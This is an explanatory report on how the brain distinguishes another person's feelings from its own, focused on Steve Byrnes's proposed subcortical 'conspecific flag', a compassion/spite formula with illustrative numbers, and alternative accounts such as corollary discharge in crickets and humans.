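# How the brain tells another person's simulated feelings from its own

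## Why the brain needs to know whose feeling it is representing

Self–other distinction is the ability to attribute a mental state, action or outcome to the right individual. People need it because other people's states affect their own. Pronizius, Bukowski and Lamm note in *Comparing self–other distinction across motor, cognitive and affective domains* (2024) that watching someone in pain reactivates some of the neural structures involved in the observer's own pain. Without this distinction, they add, observers would feel more distress of their own and less concern for the person in pain. Much of the human research on this ability concerns the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It is harder to explain how the small structures beneath the cortex could make the distinction, because they help trigger reactions such as anger and fear but have no obvious access to the cortex's information about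 whose state is whose.

Steve Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain for what it might teach about AI safety, gave the clearest example of this version in *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* (2024). A man being yelled at by a woman called Zoe may represent her anger for a fraction of a second when he looks at her. At another time, he imagines being angry himself in the future. Byrnes claims that both thoughts send a weak anger-related signal from the cortex to the hypothalamus and brainstem, mainly through the amygdala. Only the first calls for a reaction to Zoe, which may or may not be anger, depending partly on whether he loves her, hates her or looks down on her. Byrnes therefore argues that the hypothalamus or brainstem must have some way to work out whether the signal came from representing someone else's feeling.

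He offers this as a claim about how the brain has to work and cites no recording of the two signals. He went on to propose that the location of the listener's spatial attention shows the brain that a feeling is the other person's. He withdrew this solution within five months but still held that the brain has to solve the problem.

The listener's brain has more than two cases to distinguish. He may be angry now, remember being angry last week, anticipate anger as he considers confronting Zoe tomorrow, or attribute anger to Zoe. Present anger should ready the body for action, but remembered anger mostly should not. Anticipated anger should help him decide whether to confront her, and Zoe's anger should prompt whatever response people have to an angry person. If he confused anticipated anger with Zoe's anger, he would respond to an attack that nobody had made, or drop a plan because of a feeling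 that was actually Zoe's. The cases can also follow one another quickly, since according to Byrnes a thought about how Zoe feels and a thought about how one feels towards Zoe can both occur within a fraction of a second, even when Zoe is not in the room.

### Simulation and the attribution problem

Philosophers call it simulation when a person uses their own mind to understand someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates this with chess. To predict an opponent's move, a player takes on her beliefs and goals in imagination, feeds them into his own decision-making, and attributes the resulting decision to her. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched the modern theory in 1986 against theory-theory, the view that people understand other minds by drawing on a tacit body of psychological knowledge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of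 Philosophy's *Simulation theory* (2000) includes emotional responses among the things people simulate, which is what the Zoe case requires.

Philosophers disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. On the simplest view, a mental image of a banana simulates Lisa's sight of a banana because it resembles that sight. But resemblance runs both ways, and nobody thinks that Lisa's sight simulates the image. Alvin Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must fulfil one of its own functions by resembling the other. Susan Hurley objected that a mind might generate such an image from stored information about vision, as a computer program would, which is the process theory-theory describes. She defined simulation as reuse, in which the mechanism that mainly serves to produce the original state also produces the simulating state as a secondary function. Goldman replied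 that someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana reuses the visual system but hardly simulates Lisa. The encyclopedia's compromise requires both resemblance and reuse.

The problem comes from reusing one's own emotion circuits to represent someone else's feelings. If the listener had a wholly separate model of other people, as someone can model a car engine without any gut feeling about it (Byrnes's comparison), "Zoe is angry" would be an entry in that model, and its place there would show that the anger was hers. The listener's own anger circuits would not have to run. If he reuses those circuits instead, they produce an anger signal, and nothing in the signal itself identifies the anger as Zoe's.

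Adenzato, Becchio and colleagues (2005), in *Neural Correlates Underlying Action-intention and Aim-intention*, described the same difficulty for actions. They started from mirror neurons, cells in the monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do something similar. Because this activity is common to both cases, it can show what somebody is doing but not who is doing it, so they argued that the brain needs a separate "Who?" system. One candidate compares the brain's own movement commands with the sensations that come back from the moving body. This works for real movements, but an imagined movement sends back no sensations, and people still know whether they were imagining themselves or someone else. A feeling that one imagines or attributes seems more like an imagined movement than a real one, so the comparison probably can't tell a listener whose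 feeling it is either. Jeannerod and Pacherie, in *Agency, Simulation and Self-identification* (2004), nonetheless argue that the brain simulates actions whether or not anyone performs them, and that it attributes actions on the basis of this simulation.

Byrnes has something simpler in mind than the chess player's change of roles. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) considers a person who watches someone else get punched in the stomach. Over a lifetime, some circuit in the watcher's brain has learned which patterns of cortical activity go with cringing, including the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched." The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with that one, so the circuit responds to it too, but more weakly. Byrnes calls this weak response a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, and it need not lead to sympathy.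 It can also lead to envy of another person's happiness or pleasure at a rival's suffering. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he allows that even "simulation" may be too strong a word, since a learned link between Zoe and the concept of stress would be enough.

Because of this overlap, the brain needs to track whose feeling it is representing for learning as well as for choosing a reaction. When someone watches another person get punched, the circuit predicts a cringe, but no punch lands on the watcher. Ordinary error correction would then weaken the response to other people's punches a little each time, until it was gone. Byrnes proposes that the lower structures can withhold the correction if they can recognise that the punch was someone else's.

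### What the lower brain can and cannot read

Four parts of the brain matter most here. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, is where people build up most of their knowledge of the world, including what they know about Zoe. The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe, learns which situations go with which bodily and emotional reactions. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hormones, hunger and body temperature and helps drive innate behaviours such as attack. In Byrnes's example, when the body lacks food, one population of hypothalamic neurons seems to produce the sensation of hunger, make getting food rewarding, and turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing, heart rate and many fast reflexes. Its superior colliculus helps turn the eyes and head towards a sudden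 light or sound.

Byrnes sorts these parts by where their wiring comes from. The cortex, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum make up his Learning Subsystem, which starts out more or less random and learns within a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of his Steering Subsystem, whose circuits the genome specifies. The Learning Subsystem therefore includes regions below the cortex, such as the amygdala. Byrnes is not the only one to think that evolution supplies a learning cortex with specific guidance. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes its writer's 2016 proposal that the brain probably has many built-in training signals, each of which might teach a different part of the cortex what the animal needs.

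If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, who says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. Some pattern of firing in his cortex encodes this, and the pattern ought to set off an innate reaction in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But he learned every part of it (Rita, politics, veiled insults), so the genome can't have connected those neurons to the right circuit. Adding a learning process to find the connection doesn't help much, because that process needs a signal that indicates when it is right, and something has to compute that signal. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) still describes a person's understanding of the world as a "large unlabeled data structure" in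 which certain states must somehow trigger the appropriate innate reactions.

The hypothalamus can use part of the information in an imagined feeling. If the listener imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his hypothalamus can't use that information, because "saxophone" is a learned concept. But it has built-in uses for signals about arousal, body temperature or goosebumps, so it can act on an anger-related signal, whoever the anger belongs to. It can't use the information that the anger is Zoe's, because "Zoe" is also a learned concept. Byrnes currently proposes that a separate subcortical flag, which is on whenever one perceives or thinks of another person, makes up for this.

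This argument assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes grants that a critic could take the puzzle as a reason to reject that assumption. If evolution had set aside some cortical areas for representing other people, the genome could connect those areas directly to the hypothalamus. That would make the problem smaller but wouldn't eliminate it, because whether a particular remark of Rita's is an insult would still depend on things the genome could not specify in advance.

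### Sharing, marking and reacting

Three questions are easily confused: whether the same neurons represent one's own states and other people's, whether anything marks whose state is being represented, and whether that mark changes what the brain does next. This report calls the mark a "tag", meaning any signal or arrangement that lets a brain area treat a representation as another person's state and not one's own. A tag could be a dedicated signal, or the information could just arrive along a different route.

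Whether the brain shares another person's emotion, whether it tags whose emotion it is, and whether that tag changes the observer's reaction are largely separate questions. If neurons respond to both the observer's own anger and another person's, with no tag to distinguish them, the observer will probably catch the anger. A tag may exist but have no effect on anger if the cells that carry it send their output to circuits that don't influence anger. The sight of a snarl may also trigger a reaction directly, without any sharing. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* draws part of this distinction when it describes a model by Bird and Viding. In the model, exposure to someone's emotion first produces a similar emotion in the observer, which the paper calls emotional contagion. Empathy begins only when the observer attributes that emotion to the other person, which the paper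 calls other-tagging.

Anger is a difficult test case because one person's anger can make another person angry in two ways. If Zoe yells and the listener becomes angry, he may have caught her anger, which doesn't require a tag for whose feeling it is, or he may be angry at her because she is angry at him, which apparently does. Measuring his heart rate won't show which happened. Envy is easier to interpret, because contagion can't explain why another person's happiness makes the observer unhappy. Studies of anger need similar evidence to help distinguish the two explanations, such as whom the listener is angry at.

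For years researchers recorded from the motor areas of monkeys that sat alone, found cells that fired before the animal moved, and took them to reflect the animal's control of its own action. As Oka and Isoda recount in *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition* (2026), later experiments with two monkeys face to face showed that this interpretation was not always right. Some cells fire for the animal's own actions (self neurons), some for the partner's, and some for both (mirror neurons), and all three kinds are found in the cortex and below it. Researchers cannot tell a self neuron from a mirror neuron when the animal is alone. The activity of self neurons also changes according to whether the partner is a live monkey, a filmed monkey or a filmed object.

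The brain may also have no single tag for separating self from other. Pronizius and colleagues had 243 people complete three online tasks that contrasted their own state with someone else's. In one, they lifted a finger while a hand on the screen lifted the same finger or a different one. In another, they counted the discs that they, or a figure in a drawn room, could see. In the third, they heard a pleasant or unpleasant sound and rated either that sound or how pleasant a different sound would be for another person. People who were good at keeping self and other apart in one task were no better than average in the others. This would be expected if the brain solves the problem separately for movements, viewpoints and feelings, but tasks that measure individual differences poorly would give the same result. A further analysis found that the movement and viewpoint tasks were fairly similar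 and the emotional task differed from both, so findings about imitation may not apply well to anger.

### What each method can show

Single-neuron recording detects the electrical spikes of individual cells to the millisecond, so it can show that one cell responds to both individuals, but it samples few cells and can't show what their firing causes. Calcium imaging films a fluorescent signal that brightens when neurons are active. It lets researchers follow hundreds of cells in an animal for days, but its timing is less precise and it can't show causation either. Optogenetic and chemogenetic control can show causation because they make chosen neurons sensitive to light or a drug, which lets an experimenter switch them on or off, but the cells may then fire in ways they never would in ordinary life. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen across the whole living human brain, but each point in the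 image pools a very large number of neurons, so two feelings can produce a signal at the same point without sharing a single cell. Magnetic stimulation through the skull can briefly disrupt a patch of human cortex to test whether it matters for a task, but it can't directly reach the amygdala or the hypothalamus.

The hypothalamus is also hard to image in humans. Byrnes quotes the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross, who complained in 2018 that researchers studying humans ignored its role in behaviour because the region is too small to show up readily on functional MRI. Most of the direct evidence about hypothalamic neurons therefore comes from mice, while most of what researchers know about how people tell their own states from others' comes from studies of the cortex.

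## Byrnes's hypothesis of a subcortical flag for other people

Byrnes originally called his proposed subcortical signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). The flag alone isn't enough, because the cortex's feeling-related activity must also reflect the other person rather than oneself while the flag is on. He adopted this answer in 2024 after dropping a different one, and was still revising it in May 2026.

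### How the proposal developed

When Byrnes set out the problem in 2022, he already thought transient empathetic simulations were part of the answer, though he then called them "little glimpses of empathy". His reasons in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* are mostly indirect. Such simulations would arise automatically if the rest of his model of the brain were right, and he could think of no other way to build most social instincts. He also noticed that when a friend is impressed by something he did, he feels proudest at the exact moment when he imagines the friend's feeling. In a footnote, he considers how the lower brain could tell such a simulation from the feeling that comes with considering a plan. His preferred theory is that a predictor learns to fire when one attends to another human.

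In April 2024 Byrnes proposed that the brain uses the location of attention to tell the two kinds of feeling apart. *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* starts from the claim that the brainstem tracks where in space a person's attention is centred. A sudden noise draws attention to its source, and an itch draws it to a patch of skin. Byrnes supported this claim with the hand-blink reflex. Stimulating a nerve in the hand can make someone blink, but only when the hand is close to the face, so the reflex circuit must have information about the hand's position. He argued that someone who notices his own anger has his attention centred somewhere in his own body, usually the head in modern Western culture, while someone who notices Zoe's anger has it centred on Zoe. The brainstem could compare that location with the position of the body and treat the anger as someone else's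 if the two didn't match.

The idea is harder to apply when Zoe is absent, because the listener may not imagine her in a particular place. Byrnes therefore added an "is-a-person flag" to his account of the two quick thoughts, one about how Zoe feels and one about how the listener feels towards her. Both thoughts centre attention on the same spot outside the listener's body, but only the second comes with the flag, so the brainstem can tell them apart.

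In September 2024 Byrnes withdrew the claim that location identifies a simulation, though he still believed in the attention system. The only reason he gave in his note was that he had a theory he liked much better. An obvious problem with using location alone is that the listener's attention is also centred on Zoe when he admires her coat, so the brainstem would treat his pleasure as hers.

Byrnes published the replacement in November 2024, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It kept the flag but reversed its role. In April 2024 the flag had marked the thought that was not a simulation, but now it marks the moment when the lower brain should treat a feeling as someone else's. In April 2026 Byrnes renamed it the "social attention reflex", because he had come to think of it as a fast, involuntary reaction like a startle. The following month he rewrote the central steps to remove what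 he called errors and muddled thinking. The third version, posted on 27 May 2026, is a 26-page preprint.

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the text proceeds. He calls the background, the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the steps that use attention to separate self from other, but describes the particular social instincts he builds from them as speculative and oversimplified at best. He is therefore fairly confident about how the brain tells whose feeling it is, but anything he says about anger in return is speculative.

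### From seeing Zoe to detecting her feelings

In Byrnes's proposal, the process begins with innate detectors in the brainstem, which raise the flag when they fire. The superior colliculus, or possibly a small neighbouring nucleus, would pick out simple visual patterns such as a face or a human gait, and other brainstem areas would do the same for voices, touch and smell. He infers that these detectors exist from the fact that almost all animals behave differently towards their own kind, for example when they mate, fight or huddle. The detectors are crude, so a mannequin can set them off.

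Thoughts about people who aren't there must also be able to raise the flag, so it can't depend on the senses alone. Byrnes proposes that this works through a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to predict a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem from what the cortex is representing. The circuit receives an input from the cortex (its context) and a training signal (its supervisor). When its output differs from the training signal, the error adjusts the circuit so that the output is closer next time. The output can also set off the reaction by itself, so someone who has been startled by spiders comes to feel jittery when a friend says there is one behind him, before any spider appears.

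The predictor for the conspecific flag is trained on the flag itself, which real faces and voices raise. Its input includes whatever pattern of cortical activity has come to stand for Zoe. After enough encounters with people, that pattern alone raises the flag, even when nobody is in the room. The genome doesn't have to specify which neurons stand for Zoe, because the predictor learns which ones do. But the hypothalamus still gets no information about which person the pattern stands for.

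One objection is that such a predictor would learn too much. If a spider lands on an exercise bike in a basement, the circuit should start to treat exercise bikes, the basement and its lighting as frightening. Byrnes mostly accepts this. He thinks each does become weak evidence of danger, usually too weak to notice, and that encountering several exercise bikes without incident removes the association. By the same reasoning, an empty meeting room should raise the conspecific flag slightly.

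In Byrnes's account, once the flag is on, it briefly draws attention away from the body, so the feelings that the cortex represents no longer have to match the body's actual state. He compares this to vision. A person can picture a dress while looking at a swamp because his higher visual areas are temporarily disconnected from his eyes. When he attends to what is in front of him, those areas have to fit the input from his eyes. Byrnes argues that interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, works the same way, so the feelings represented in the cortex have to match the body while the person attends to it. Meanwhile, the reflex that turns the person's eyes and head towards Zoe also makes her the subject of his thought.

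The cortex's models of feelings then settle into whatever best fits the rest of its activity, which is about Zoe. In Byrnes's example, a person learns from his own life that smiling goes with pleasure. When he sees Zoe smile, the association works in reverse, so the idea of smiling activates the idea of pleasure. His own body doesn't contradict that idea, because he isn't attending to his body then.

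Byrnes argues that a learned association, like the one between smiling and pleasure, is enough for this to work, even if the thought "she is happy" seems to have little in common with being happy. The main alternative is that people are born with direct reactions to particular facial expressions. Byrnes doubts that this is the main explanation because blind people seem to him to have normal social intuitions, though he cites no study.

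In the last step, a second kind of predictor converts this cortical activity into a signal that the lower brain can use. Its input comes from the cortex's models of feelings, and its training signal is one's own actual state, such as anger or physiological arousal (a faster heartbeat, alertness and so on). It learns only while one attends to one's own body, because someone absorbed in a novel about an enraged hero may be representing rage while his body is nearly calm. In the 2026 revision, Byrnes calls this predictor an "interoceptive concept finder". It keeps producing output when learning is off, so it can still respond to other people's feelings. Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that ordinary learning would soon remove this response.

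When the listener looks at Zoe, the predictor that learned from his own anger responds to hers. A gate in the hypothalamus or brainstem lets this signal through to the social circuits only while the flag is on. The tag therefore consists of the flag, which is a dedicated signal, and the withdrawal of attention from the body, which ensures that the anger signal arriving with the flag is about somebody else. Without that withdrawal, the flag would still be on, but the anger could be the listener's own.

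### "Zoe is stressed" and "Zoe stresses me"

Seeing Zoe can be stressful because she looks stressed, or because she is a tyrannical boss and talking with her usually leaves the listener stressed. Byrnes (2024) proposes that the brain distinguishes these cases using two predictors of the listener's own physiological arousal, which take different inputs and learn over different periods.

One predictor gets its input from the cortex's visual models and learns while the listener attends to what he sees. It learns that his heart usually speeds up just after Zoe walks towards his desk, so it starts to raise his arousal as soon as she appears. The other predictor gets its input from the cortex's models of feelings and learns while he attends to his own body. It learns only that the conscious feeling of arousal goes with actual arousal, but that is enough to give the hypothalamus a usable signal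 whenever the idea of arousal is active in the cortex, as it can be when Zoe looks stressed.

The visual predictor should respond strongly and the feelings predictor weakly if Zoe is a calm tyrant, and the reverse should happen if she is a harmless colleague panicking about a deadline. Byrnes thinks each predictor is also useful outside social life. A predictor that works directly from sights and sounds gives faster warning of danger, while one that works from ideas of feelings helps with planning because it lets the hypothalamus respond to how a possible plan might feel.

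This argument has a gap. Byrnes says that once attention leaves the body, any feelings active in the cortex will have some association with Zoe, and he takes these to be how Zoe seems to feel. But if she has bullied the listener for years, his idea of Zoe is also strongly associated with his own stress. Seeing her could activate the idea of stress even if she were relaxed, and the feelings predictor would wrongly indicate that she was stressed. Byrnes states that this predictor won't respond to the fact that conversations with Zoe are stressful for the listener, but the separate inputs don't guarantee this. The cortex would also have to distinguish what Zoe feels from what the listener feels around her when it activates the idea of stress. It may well do so, since people rarely confuse the two in conversation, but then the cortex is making part of the distinction that the hypothesis assigns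 to the flag.

### The compassion/spite circuit as a formula

Byrnes's main example of a social instinct is a circuit that makes other people's feelings rewarding or unpleasant, depending on whether one regards them as friends or enemies. He draws it as a diagram. Written as an equation, which is a simplification of his diagram, it becomes:

social reward = flag × friend-or-enemy value × arousal × predicted pleasure or displeasure

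The flag is 1 when one perceives or thinks of another person and 0 otherwise. The friend-or-enemy value runs from +1 for a close friend to −1 for a bitter enemy. Arousal runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person. The last term runs from −1 (misery) to +1 (delight) and comes from a feelings predictor that learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure. The numbers below are invented to show how the terms interact and don't come from Byrnes.

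| Situation | Flag | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Predicted pleasure | Social reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly neighbour is miserable | 1 | +0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.24 |
| An equally well-liked boss is just as miserable | 1 | +0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| An enemy is just as miserable | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | +0.24 |
| The enemy is pleased | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | +0.6 | −0.24 |
| A private memory of one's own misery | 0 | any | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

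The neighbour's misery is unpleasant, which gives the listener a reason to help. The boss's misery has twice the effect because more depends on the boss. The enemy's misery is rewarding because the friend-or-enemy value has the opposite sign from a friend's. The private memory gives zero in this circuit, which means the brain doesn't treat it as somebody else's suffering. The memory can still be unpleasant through other routes.

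The arousal term in the formula refers to the listener's own arousal, which the visual predictor can raise when an important person walks in. It doesn't include the other person's apparent arousal. If the brain confused the two, a stranger's panic would make the stranger seem important.

Byrnes leaves the origin of the friend-or-enemy value mostly open. He suggests that it moves towards "friend" when good things happen around someone, even something as simple as being fed when hungry. An extremely negative value would trigger physical attack, while a mildly negative one would only produce dislike. He also doubts that arousal simply multiplies the other terms. Very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed, and a product of four terms can't represent that because it is zero whenever the other person seems to feel nothing in particular.

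Byrnes also uses the circuit to explain failures of sympathy. *Social drives 1* (2025) lists five ways someone can fail to respond to another person's suffering, each corresponding to a term in the formula. The observer may not think about the other person at all, or may do so without raising the flag, for instance by focusing on the person's deformities instead of their face. In both cases the flag is 0. The observer may see the person as an enemy, which reverses the sign, or as unimportant, which makes the arousal term small. Or the observer may wrongly believe that the person is fine, so the predicted displeasure is missing. Because sympathy is unpleasant, people have a motive to bring about any of these failures, and looking away is the easiest way to do so.

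The circuit should also make people want to be liked. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation with you, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. Over many such encounters, you learn to want your friends to feel pleasure when they think of you, as well as in general. Byrnes therefore divides the circuit's effects into four. A friend's feelings produce "Sympathy Reward", or "Approval Reward" if the friend is thinking about you. An enemy's feelings produce "Schadenfreude Reward", or "Provocation Reward" if the enemy is thinking about you, which he says makes people want to pick fights with their enemies.

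### A possible circuit for reciprocal anger

Provocation Reward is the closest thing in Byrnes's text to reciprocal anger (anger towards someone because they are angry at oneself). It can explain why someone enjoys annoying an enemy, but not why a calm person becomes angry when a stranger shouts at him. The compassion/spite formula can't explain that either. If anger counts as displeasure, a friend's anger gives a negative reward, which would feel like hurt or guilt, and an enemy's anger gives a positive one, which would feel like satisfaction.

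Byrnes says only that Zoe's anger might make the listener angry in return, depending on other inputs. He does sketch a circuit for a different instinct, the "drive to feel feared", in which a person finds it rewarding when someone else seems afraid or submissive. It uses the same flag and gate, with a predictor trained on one's own fear. The following sketch adapts that design to anger, and it goes beyond anything Byrnes has proposed:

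added anger = flag × other's predicted anger × directed at me × arousal × hostility × (1 − own fear)

Every term runs from 0 to 1. A predictor that learned from the listener's own anger estimates the other person's anger. Hostility is high for enemies and lower for friends, but not zero, because people do get angry at friends. The last term reduces anger when the listener is frightened, so he is more likely to back down than to shout back. The result adds to his own anger and could also shift the friend-or-enemy value towards "enemy".

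Suppose a stranger yells at the listener, with predicted anger at 0.8, hostility at 0.5, the listener's own fear at 0.1, and the other terms at 1. The added anger is 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36. If the listener is terrified, with fear at 0.9, the added anger falls to 0.04. If the stranger is yelling at somebody else, "directed at me" is 0 and the circuit adds no anger. These numbers are also invented, but they show why reciprocal anger needs more information than sympathy does.

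"Directed at me" is the hardest term to account for. Byrnes thinks the brainstem has a detector for eye contact, which would show that Zoe is attending to the listener, but she may also look at him while complaining about her landlord. Such errors hardly matter for the wish to be liked, which builds up over many encounters in which the other person's feelings usually do concern oneself. A burst of anger is a single response to one person, so an error has immediate consequences. The brain would probably need another predictor that learned from past quarrels which situations come before an attack or a shout at close range. Byrnes's framework allows such a predictor, but he doesn't describe one.

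The same framework offers a separate explanation of emotional contagion, in which the listener catches Zoe's anger. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that when a prediction of someone else's feeling is strong and lasts long enough, the hypothalamus and brainstem start to treat it as a description of one's own state, and the listener's feelings then match Zoe's. On this view, contagion requires a sustained signal, while a brief one that passes through the gate could produce reciprocal anger. Their targets should also differ. Someone who has caught Zoe's anger at her landlord should be angry at the landlord or at nobody in particular, while someone reacting to her anger should be angry at Zoe.

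### Two hard cases

Suppose the listener is already furious when he turns to face Zoe, who is calm. His hypothalamus is in an angry state, and his cortex represents that anger because he has been attending to it. When he looks at her, the flag should draw his attention away from his body, and seeing her calm face should replace the idea of anger in his cortex with the idea of calm. His hypothalamus would then receive a signal that Zoe is calm, even though it is still producing anger.

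This works only if the switch is fast and complete. Byrnes says elsewhere that the cortex can retrieve its own activity from about half a second earlier. If the idea of anger stayed active that long, the listener's own anger would pass through the gate and count as Zoe's. The reciprocal-anger circuit would then make him angrier because she seemed angry, which could make her seem angrier still. The withdrawal of attention is needed to prevent this loop.

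Byrnes's own experience suggests that an angry person can sometimes still simulate another person's calm. He writes that when he is angry, noticing that the person he is talking to is happy and calm can make him angrier. The compassion/spite formula allows for this because it treats an enemy's pleasure as unpleasant. But this is one person's introspection, and he could also have recognised the other person's calm through ordinary reasoning, without simulating it.

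The second case is harder for the hypothesis to explain. The listener is alone and imagines himself losing his temper with Zoe tomorrow. The thought includes Zoe, so the learned predictor should raise the flag. It also includes anger, so the feelings predictor should respond. The flag and the anger signal arrive together, just as they do when Zoe is angry, so the gate would treat his anticipated anger as hers. Withdrawing attention from his body doesn't help, because the anger he imagines isn't in his body yet.

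Byrnes can't avoid this by saying that the flag stays off when the other person is absent, because he uses it to explain why people care about the happiness of friends who are far away. His best reply is probably the one he used in April 2024, that what seems to be one thought is several in quick succession. The flag would be on while the listener thinks of Zoe and off while he thinks of his own anger. A brief reflex, as Byrnes later described the flag, suits this reply better than a signal that stays on for as long as the listener has Zoe in mind. But the flag would still have to turn off before the thought of his own anger begins, and Byrnes gives no mechanism that would ensure this.

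The reply is also hard to check from experience. Byrnes warns that people don't notice shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second, either at the time or afterwards, so they can't tell by introspection whether "I am angry at Zoe" is one thought or two. If the brain does make this mistake, people who rehearse a quarrel should come away with the impression that the other person is hostile. Some people do talk themselves into a grievance like this, but they could just as well get there by reasoning about what the other person would say.

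### Predictions and missing locations

The hypothesis predicts that some group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem responds to other members of the species, regardless of which sense detects them, and also when the animal or person only thinks of one. A cell that responded only to a smell or only to a face would be one of the detectors rather than the flag. The hypothesis also predicts that the cortex should respond less to signals from the body within a fraction of a second after these cells become active. This second prediction distinguishes Byrnes's proposal from the weaker idea that the brain detects other people, which could fit many theories.

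The two predictors of arousal should also be separable. Someone with damage to one might recognise that Zoe is stressed but not become tense when his own tyrannical boss approaches, and damage to the other might have the opposite effect. The hypothesis also implies that social instincts respond directly only to what others seem to feel. Working out whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing involves taking her perspective too, but the flag has no particular role in it, and the hypothalamus does not use the answer.

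Byrnes's hypothesis predicts some differences between people. Someone who barely reacts to a person in the corner of his eye, but reacts reliably to eye contact, should want admiration more than he feels compassion. Byrnes thinks this may be common in people with generally low arousal, though he hasn't checked. He expects the reverse in many autistic people, who may respond strongly to people nearby but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. Both predictions are weak tests because many other things affect how much people care about status, and because neither prediction depends on how the brain separates self from other.

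Rats may have part of the circuit. Byrnes cites one experiment in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and another in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He concedes that simpler explanations could account for these results, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. If rats have the spiteful half of the circuit, they should also try to harm rats they dislike, but he found no evidence either way on whether they do.

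A failed search for the flag would be hard to interpret, because Byrnes can say little about where most of these parts are:

| Part | Byrnes's best guess | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors of people | Superior colliculus | May lie partly or wholly in a neighbouring nucleus |
| Conspecific flag | Medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus | Could be elsewhere in the hypothalamus or brainstem |
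| Predictor that uses sights and sounds | Amygdala | Which cells |
| Predictor that uses ideas of feelings | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex | Could be the insula, the precuneus or part of the striatum |
| Withdrawal of attention from the body | Less acetylcholine, or perhaps more serotonin | He has no strong opinion |
| Friend-or-enemy value | Two opposed groups of cells, probably in the medial hypothalamus | Which cells, and what sets the value |
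| Arousal | Locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus of about 30,000 neurons in humans | Whether a single number can describe arousal |

Arousal is the easiest of these to measure. The locus coeruleus can change its activity within half a second, but the pupils change over about a second, which is probably too slow to follow a simulation that lasts a fraction of a second. To find the flag itself, Byrnes suggests that researchers identify the cells that detect faces, trace which cells they send signals to, and study those targets one at a time. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would make the tracing much easier, and he thinks one could be ready within years rather than decades.

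## Other accounts of how self and other are kept apart

Nobody has found Byrnes's flag, and the brain may not need one. Researchers have proposed at least five other ways the brain could keep self and other apart. Most began as accounts of movement, vision or reasoning, so they need adapting before they apply to an angry face. Each also has to explain how the listener distinguishes Zoe's anger from anger he feels now, remembers or expects to feel, and how that distinction reaches the hypothalamus in a form it can use.

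### Comparison with a copy of one's own command

When an animal moves, it changes what it sees, hears and feels. According to the oldest account, the brain's motor areas send its sensory areas a signal about each movement command, and the sensory areas use it to discount the sensations the movement causes. Neuroscientists call this signal a corollary discharge, or an efference copy if it contains a prediction that the sensory area subtracts from its input.

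Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, trace the terms "efference copy" and "corollary discharge" to 1950. That year, von Holst and Mittelstaedt published an experiment in which they rotated a blowfly's head by 180 degrees, reversing the direction the scene moved across its eyes. A normal fly turns to follow a moving scene, but not when its own movement causes the motion. The altered fly circled continuously once it started to move. If flies switched off the reflex while moving, this one would not have circled. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly subtracts the motion it expects from the motion it sees. In their account, the rotation put the two in opposite directions, so the subtraction increased the motion instead of cancelling it.

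The clearest evidence at the level of single cells comes from crickets. A male's song can exceed 100 decibels at its source, and his ears are on his front legs. As Fukutomi and Carlson describe, Poulet and Hedwig recorded from auditory neurons in singing males. The neurons fired less in response to the male's own song than to 100-decibel pulses when he was at rest. The researchers then removed one forewing so that the wings moved silently, and the neurons were still inhibited in time with the wing movements. Finally, they cut all the relevant nerves except the auditory ones, so the body could no longer send back information about the movement. The inhibition still kept time with the motor commands, so it had to come from the commands themselves.

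Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced the inhibition of a singing cricket's auditory neurons to a single neuron that takes no part in producing the song. Activating this neuron suppressed the auditory neurons, and inactivating it removed the inhibition during singing. No other account in this section has such direct causal evidence. The neuron also shows how simple a tag can be, since it only has to signal when the animal is singing.

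Other animals learn what to expect from their commands. Certain African fish emit electric pulses, and one experiment paired each command for a pulse with an artificial stimulus. Within minutes, neurons in the fish's brain had almost stopped responding to the stimulus. When the experimenter removed the stimulus, the command alone produced an inverted version of the original response. Such learning matters for human feelings because the genome can't specify everything a person will need to predict.

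A person's auditory cortex responds less to their own voice as they speak than to a recording of it, or to a version that an experimenter distorts as they speak. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes a circuit that "tags" a sound as one's own when it matches the sound the brain predicted. More than a dozen studies have found that this suppression is weaker in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of psychosis. Whitford and Ford think this deficit may help explain why some patients attribute sensations they produced themselves to someone else.

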